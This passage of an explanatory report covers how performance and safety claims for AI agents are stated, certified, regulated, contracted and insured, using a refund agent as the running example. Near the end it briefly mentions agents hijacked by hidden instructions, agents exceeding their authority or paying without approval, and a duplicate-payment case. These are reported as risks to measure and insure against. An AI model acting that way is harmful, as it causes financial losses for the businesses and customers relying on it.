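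In one version, people could adjust the sliders but couldn't correct the translated rules. Five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. One said, "I can't trust the material it produces." Giving up was sensible because a checker with the wrong rules produces what Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

If a user sets a rule's slider below full strictness, the system may leave the rule out of a check, or accept a plan that breaks it and notify the user. One participant chose 70% for the rule that no one may travel without an escort. Four participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did, so they could easily have misjudged what a "valid" plan guaranteed.

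### Three common misreadings

People often take an average as a promise about their own case. Suppose the refund agent settles 891 of 900 simple requests and 59 of 100 disputed ones on time, which is 95% overall. A customer with a disputed refund has a 59% chance of getting it settled on time, not 95%. Arkin and colleagues point out that buyers of military systems used to ask for a single figure averaged over many missions and environments, whereas an operator needs one for a specific mission. The supplier can report a separate figure for each kind of request if it has tested enough of each.

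Another mistake is to treat proof of one property as proof of general safety. Tausch and colleagues give the example of proving that a robo-advisor always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a risk-averse customer. The customer can still lose money if the market falls or the program defines "low risk" poorly. They encourage this mistake themselves by describing verification as an "absolute level of reliability". A user should ask exactly which property was proved, then name a harm that it doesn't rule out.

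A confidence level is also easy to mistake for a success rate. Suppose a supplier tests the refund agent on only 21 requests and sees no failures. It can truthfully claim with 99% confidence that the agent fails on at most 20% of requests, or with 90% confidence that it fails on at most 10.4%. With the same test results, a higher confidence level means a higher limit on the failure rate, and so a weaker claim about failures.

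Other uses of the word "confidence" add to the confusion. In the display by Lyons and colleagues, "High Confidence" marks predictions of exactly 0 or 1. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), the AI's confidence levels are estimates that users compare with their own performance. Showing these estimates made people rate the AI as more accurate but did not significantly change their trust in it. None of the experiments above measured how many people mistake a statistical confidence level for a success rate.

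### A claim that a shop can act on

Suppose a supplier advertises its refund agent as "95% accurate and formally verified". The shop's manager can't tell from this which requests to leave to the agent. The supplier could replace "95% accurate" with the following:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | Version 4.1 pays an eligible refund within ten minutes of the request. |
| Conditions | The chat is in English, the order is less than 30 days old, refunds on it total at most 200 dollars and the code service is working. Last quarter, 700 of every 1,000 eligible requests qualified. |
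| Figure | On average, the agent pays at least 94 of every 100 qualifying refunds on time. In our test of 1,000 requests, drawn at random from September 2026, it paid 962 on time. |
| Confidence level | 99%. Our method gives a correct limit in at least 99 of 100 such tests. This is not the success rate. |
| Exclusions | Disputed requests, which you should send to an employee. The figure also doesn't cover the accuracy of the agent's messages. |
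| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the language model, prompt, tools or program. |

At 95% confidence, the same test would support "at least 95 of every 100", but using 95 for both would make the confidence level and the guaranteed rate easier to confuse. The manager can also use the stated guarantee to plan staffing. If the agent only just meets it, a shop with 1,000 qualifying requests a month should expect about 60 late payments in an average month and more than 70 in about one month in 12.

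"Formally verified" needs its own statement: "The payment program never pays a refund on an account before the customer has passed the identity check for that account. We proved this for any output of the language model, assuming that the agent has no other way to pay. Someone who steals the customer's phone may still pass the check." This statement also needs its own expiry condition, which is any change to the payment program or the agent's tools.

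The shop could test whether the new wording improves decisions by giving half its managers the advertisement and the other half the new statements. All the managers would then see the same 20 past requests and say which ones they would leave to the agent. They would score a point each time they left the agent a request it had handled properly or kept back one it had got wrong.

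## Certification, law, contracts and insurance behind a guarantee

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent promised that at least 94 of every 100 qualifying refunds would arrive on time, and last month only 80 of every 100 did. Whether the shop gets any money depends mostly on its contract and perhaps on an insurance policy. A regulator might act against the supplier for advertising a figure without evidence, but that wouldn't necessarily compensate the shop. If the agent had a certificate, the certifier usually owes the shop nothing, because it only judged the evidence before the agent went into service.

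These parties also look for different evidence. A certifier examines how the supplier built and tested the system. An advertising regulator asks what evidence the supplier had when it made the claim. A court asks whether the supplier broke a term of the contract and whether the breach caused the loss. An insurer wants to know how many claims to expect and how large they will be.

### Learned components in aircraft

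Aviation has some of the strictest rules for certifying software, and neural networks fit them badly. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to lines of code and check that their tests have run all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the second check is nearly worthless for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

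The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The applicant must document where the data came from, test the network on independent data and show that it tolerates small changes in its input. To meet one objective, the applicant must also give a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new data, such as a PAC-Bayes bound. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically meet this objective with a mixture of extensive testing and theory. EASA is still exploring formal verification of networks as one acceptable method and doesn't require it.

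The applicant must also show that the network performs as well after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. If the hardware changes, the applicant must work out which parts of the evidence to renew. These requirements should catch many of the differences between computers that ordinary verifiers don't cover.

EASA's requirements are not yet final. Its current guidance, Issue 2 of its concept paper, dates from March 2024 and covers AI that assists or cooperates with people (EASA, 2026). A draft of Issue 3, dated 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and EASA invited comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA is developing binding rules separately. It proposed general specifications in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

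In the meantime, EASA sets special conditions for each application. At first it accepts only networks that learn before deployment from labelled examples. It also excludes software at assurance levels A and B, the two highest, which apply where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual applications instead of general guidance. In its first notable case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. Collins chose a function at level D, well below A and B, because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations.

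A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both regulators could accept. The 2025 paper *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, on hardware for neural networks, predicts that EASA will recognise the standard, which would let a company comply with the coming rules by following it.

The standard is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that stop learning before deployment, up to level C. It will leave out information security and human factors. A company could use the standard to seek approval for a network that suggests altitudes, but not for one whose error could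 destroy the aircraft.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects more fundamentally to the draft's focus on how developers build a network instead of how well the finished network performs. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. This is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so evidence about the process remains useful. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that similarly found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some certification objectives.

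### Road vehicles and the safety argument

Under UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars and trucks, a company has to argue that its vehicle is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. This argument is called a safety case, and it is a type of assurance case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard as technology-neutral and non-prescriptive. The company can therefore support its claims with proofs, trials or both.

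UL 4600 also fills a gap in older car standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that those standards cover hardware and software faults and functions that perform inadequately, but are insufficient for highly automated vehicles.

A safety case makes the company explain why its evidence is enough, which a list of passed tests doesn't do. But two vehicles can both conform to UL 4600 and have quite different crash rates. Philip Koopman, an author of the standard, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, not zero. A buyer should ask what rate the company considered acceptable and who assessed the safety case. The standard allows both self-assessment and independent assessment.

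| Scheme | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Issue 2 published in 2024, Issue 3 in draft, binding rules proposed | Testing, limits on error with new data, and records of the data and training |
| FAA's case-by-case agreements | In use for a low-risk function | Testing of the network within stated operating conditions |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | A controlled development process and tests against performance thresholds |
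| UL 4600 | Third edition published in March 2023 | An argument supported by evidence of the company's choice |

None of these schemes requires a mathematical proof about a neural network. A certificate may be good evidence of careful engineering, but a buyer who needs a proof has to ask for it separately.

### What the EU makes suppliers declare

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" systems to state how well their products perform. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested, along with known circumstances that could affect performance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, part of the law's preamble, also urges suppliers to present this information clearly and without misleading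 statements.

The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number or say how to measure it. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 40 of them are suitable. An agent that rejects everyone is right about 960 applicants, so its accuracy is 96%. That figure alone doesn't show the employer that the agent rejects every suitable applicant, so the instructions also need to give the share of suitable applicants it accepts.

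These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules for areas such as recruitment, credit and education were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
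| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these standards will create a presumption of conformity once they are published in the EU's official journal. A supplier that follows them can expect regulators to treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again.

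Many agents will remain outside these duties. Paying refunds isn't among the listed areas, so the shop's agent is probably not high-risk, though it must already tell customers that they are talking to an AI. The hospital delivery robot may also be outside them. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment removed AI in products under the Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

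Older systems can also be exempt. If a supplier puts a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design, although public authorities have a separate rule. An employer who buys this agent in 2029 might therefore receive no declared accuracy figure, but can still ask for one in the contract.

### The FTC's case against Workado

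In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that advertises performance it can't support. According to the FTC's announcement of its case against Workado, the company advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate. The FTC also disputed Workado's claim that it had developed the detector using blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

Workado could have discovered the gap by trying the detector on 20 ordinary texts. A detector with 98% accuracy would get 15 or fewer right in less than one in 20,000 such tests, while one with 53% accuracy would do so in about 99% of them. A sample of 20 is too small to establish 98% accuracy, but it would almost certainly have refuted the claim.

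The commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. Workado must have evidence before it makes a claim, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. The terms the FTC lists don't include refunds, so a customer who relied on the 98% claim would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

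The order requires "competent and reliable evidence", but what counts as such evidence for AI is still unsettled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects the evidence to include information about how a company trained and tested its model. A sensible minimum would be a test on the kinds of input the advertisement mentions.

### What English law expects of a supplier

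Where no law sets a level of performance, the shop depends on its contract. In England, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a term to service contracts requiring the supplier to use reasonable care and skill. According to a guide to English law on Mondaq, this term applies to how the supplier develops the agent, judged by industry standards. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions reach any level of accuracy.

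Suppose a supplier tests its refund agent carefully, tells the shop about known weaknesses and corrects faults as they appear, but the agent still pays one refund in ten to the wrong customer. The supplier may well have used reasonable care and skill. If so, the shop has no claim under a term that requires only that. If the contract had promised that at most one refund in 100 would go wrong, the supplier would have broken it however careful it had been.

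Contracts often replace the statutory term with "good industry practice". The guide suggests that for agents this might include testing before deployment, starting with narrow tasks, and logging incidents. Like reasonable care, good industry practice is a standard for the supplier's work and probably doesn't require the agent to make no mistakes.

Suppliers rarely promise more because they know their agents make errors, and they can't foresee all of those errors. They also can't control everything that affects the result. For example, a shop might connect the agent to an outdated list of orders and then blame it for refunding the wrong ones. This limited control is a good reason to state operating conditions but a weaker reason to refuse any promise. A supplier with test results could promise a success rate somewhat below the measured one.

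Many contracts go further and move the risk to the customer by excluding liability for wrong outputs and requiring the customer to have people review what the agent does. The review requirement conflicts with the purpose of an autonomous agent. If the shop lets the agent pay refunds overnight without review, it may be breaching the contract every night. The guide says it is unclear how courts would treat such terms for highly autonomous agents, partly because courts are reluctant to reduce a supplier's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent".

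Even when a supplier has broken the contract, the shop has to prove that the breach caused its loss. This is difficult because an agent may act differently when someone repeats the same conversation, so the shop should insist on detailed logs. It should also check the contract's limit on damages, which is often about one year's fees. A shop that pays £30,000 a year and loses £200,000 because of the agent might recover only £30,000.

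### Paying for software or for an outcome

A legal update on Mondaq compares ordinary software contracts with the kind companies usually use to outsource work such as invoicing or customer service. Under a software contract, the customer gets access to a program and takes responsibility for its use. The supplier often provides the program "as is" and promises only that it will be available, for instance 99.99% of the time, which allows about four minutes of downtime a month. An agent could meet this target while sending refunds to the wrong people, because the target only measures whether the program is available.

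In a service-style contract, the supplier agrees to complete certain tasks with its agents. The contract states what the agents may do, when they must ask a person, and how well they must perform, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly. The supplier can also promise that its agents will stay within their authority, which is easier to accept if hand-written software enforces the limits. The customer gets the right to inspect the agents' decision logs.

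These contracts suit agents better because the supplier promises something the customer wants, but the agreed level needs some margin, like the refund agent's monthly target. With 200 invoices a month, an agent that gets 99% right on average still misses a 99% target in about one month in three, so its supplier should promise less or expect to pay often.

The usual remedy is a service credit, a reduction in the next bill. Credits give the supplier a reason to keep its agent working well, but they may be far too small to cover the customer's loss. If the fee is $3,000 a month and the credit is 10%, the customer gets $300 off, even if one of the agent's mistakes was a duplicate payment of $20,000. Some suppliers want the credit to be the only remedy, and a customer that agrees may have to bear the other $19,700.

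Broader contracts can also include indemnities, which are promises to cover claims from third parties. A supplier might pay if its recruitment agent discriminates against applicants, unless the customer provided faulty data or approved the decision. The customer should check that this exception doesn't cover approvals that staff gave without seeing the relevant facts.

### Insurance that covers agents

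A contract only helps if the supplier can pay, and the supplier isn't responsible for many losses. Ordinary business insurance may not help either. National Law Review reports that insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to some policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI.

In February 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced insurance for voice agents built with technology from ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The insurance comes with a certificate from AIUC, which certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC says the process runs a system through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations based on real failures, such as invented answers and hidden instructions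 that hijack an agent.

That is a substantial test, and insurers need this kind of data to set a price. AIUC says the results "proved the robustness" of the product, but the announcement doesn't include the number of failures. If there had been none in 5,000 random trials, the failure rate for attacks of the same kind would be at most 0.06%, at 95% confidence. A buyer can't calculate any bound without knowing the number of failures and how the attacks were selected.

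The certificate also covers a platform that companies have used to deploy more than three million agents, according to AIUC. Each company can give its agents different instructions and tools, so the test results may not apply to a particular agent. The announcement lists no insurer, coverage limit or exclusions. An ElevenLabs customer should ask for the policy and check whether its agent qualifies.

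Newsmax reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, itself tests a model for weaknesses and examines the client's risk management before offering cover. It declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers companies that develop or use AI. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, says that no technical method can completely prevent a model's errors. Newsmax doesn't report what triggers a payment under either insurer's policies or how much they pay.

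An existing policy for employees may not cover software, although AIUC compares insuring agents to insuring employees. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax about a property company that tried to cover its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

A policy from the US insurer Cowbell, due to become available on 1 January 2027, has a clearer trigger. It covers an "AI Incident", according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). An incident can occur when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. The definition also includes manipulation by an attacker, unstable behaviour and gradual changes in a model. The policy may pay for direct losses, investigations and third-party claims.

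The policy's trigger differs from the refund agent's guarantee, so the guarantee could be broken without the shop having a valid claim, or the shop could have a valid claim even though the guarantee was met. The table applies the reported definition to four events, but the full policy wording would decide each case.

| Event | Does it break the agent's guarantee? | Is it an "AI Incident"? |
|---|---|---|
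| The agent pays $500 without a manager's approval | Yes | Probably, since it acted without required approval |
| Only 80 of 100 refunds arrive on time | Yes | Doubtful, unless unstable behaviour or a change in the model caused the delay |
| A thief with a stolen phone enters the right code and gets $150 | No | Doubtful, since the agent stayed within its authority |
| The agent tells a customer the wrong deadline for returns | No | Probably, since its output was inaccurate |

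Cowbell's example resembles the first event. An agent that pays a company's bills misreads the approval records and releases duplicate payments. One recipient then goes out of business, so the company can't recover all its money. The policy could cover such a loss, but a program that blocks unapproved payments would prevent it.

Bacudo's report gives no limit or exclusions for this policy either. It says Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that the insurer isn't licensed in the customer's state and that the state's guarantee fund won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

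### What a payout can and can't do

The best argument for insurance is that it compensates people even when nobody was careless. It also gives the insurer a financial reason to investigate the agent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss. The insurer must collect $2,000 a year just to cover expected claims. If moving the payment credentials out of the agent's reach halves the risk, expected claims fall by $1,000 a year, and the insurer can offer part of the saving as a discount. Cowbell, an insurer, already considers how closely a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them.

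However, buying a policy does not change how the agent works, so the policy makes failure less likely only if someone changes the agent or its controls. It could make failure more likely, because a fully insured shop has less reason to pay for improvements. Insurers can reduce this problem by making policyholders bear the first part of every loss.

An insurer can make a profit without knowing whether a particular payment will go wrong, if it predicts the average loss across all its customers. Agents are harder to insure than, say, houses against fire, because many customers may use the same language model, so their agents can fail together. Suppose 1,000 insured shops each have an independent 1% chance of a large loss in a year. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. But if a bad model update makes all the agents fail together once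 in 100 years, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 claims arrive at once and the insurer may be unable to pay.

An insurance payment can largely make up for a wrong refund if the policy covers the whole loss. It is a poor remedy when a recruitment agent rejects someone who then spends a year without work, or when an agent publishes a patient's medical records. If the hospital robot kills a patient, a payment can help the family with expenses but can't undo the death. Even a hospital with excellent insurance should therefore ask how often the robot's detector misses people.
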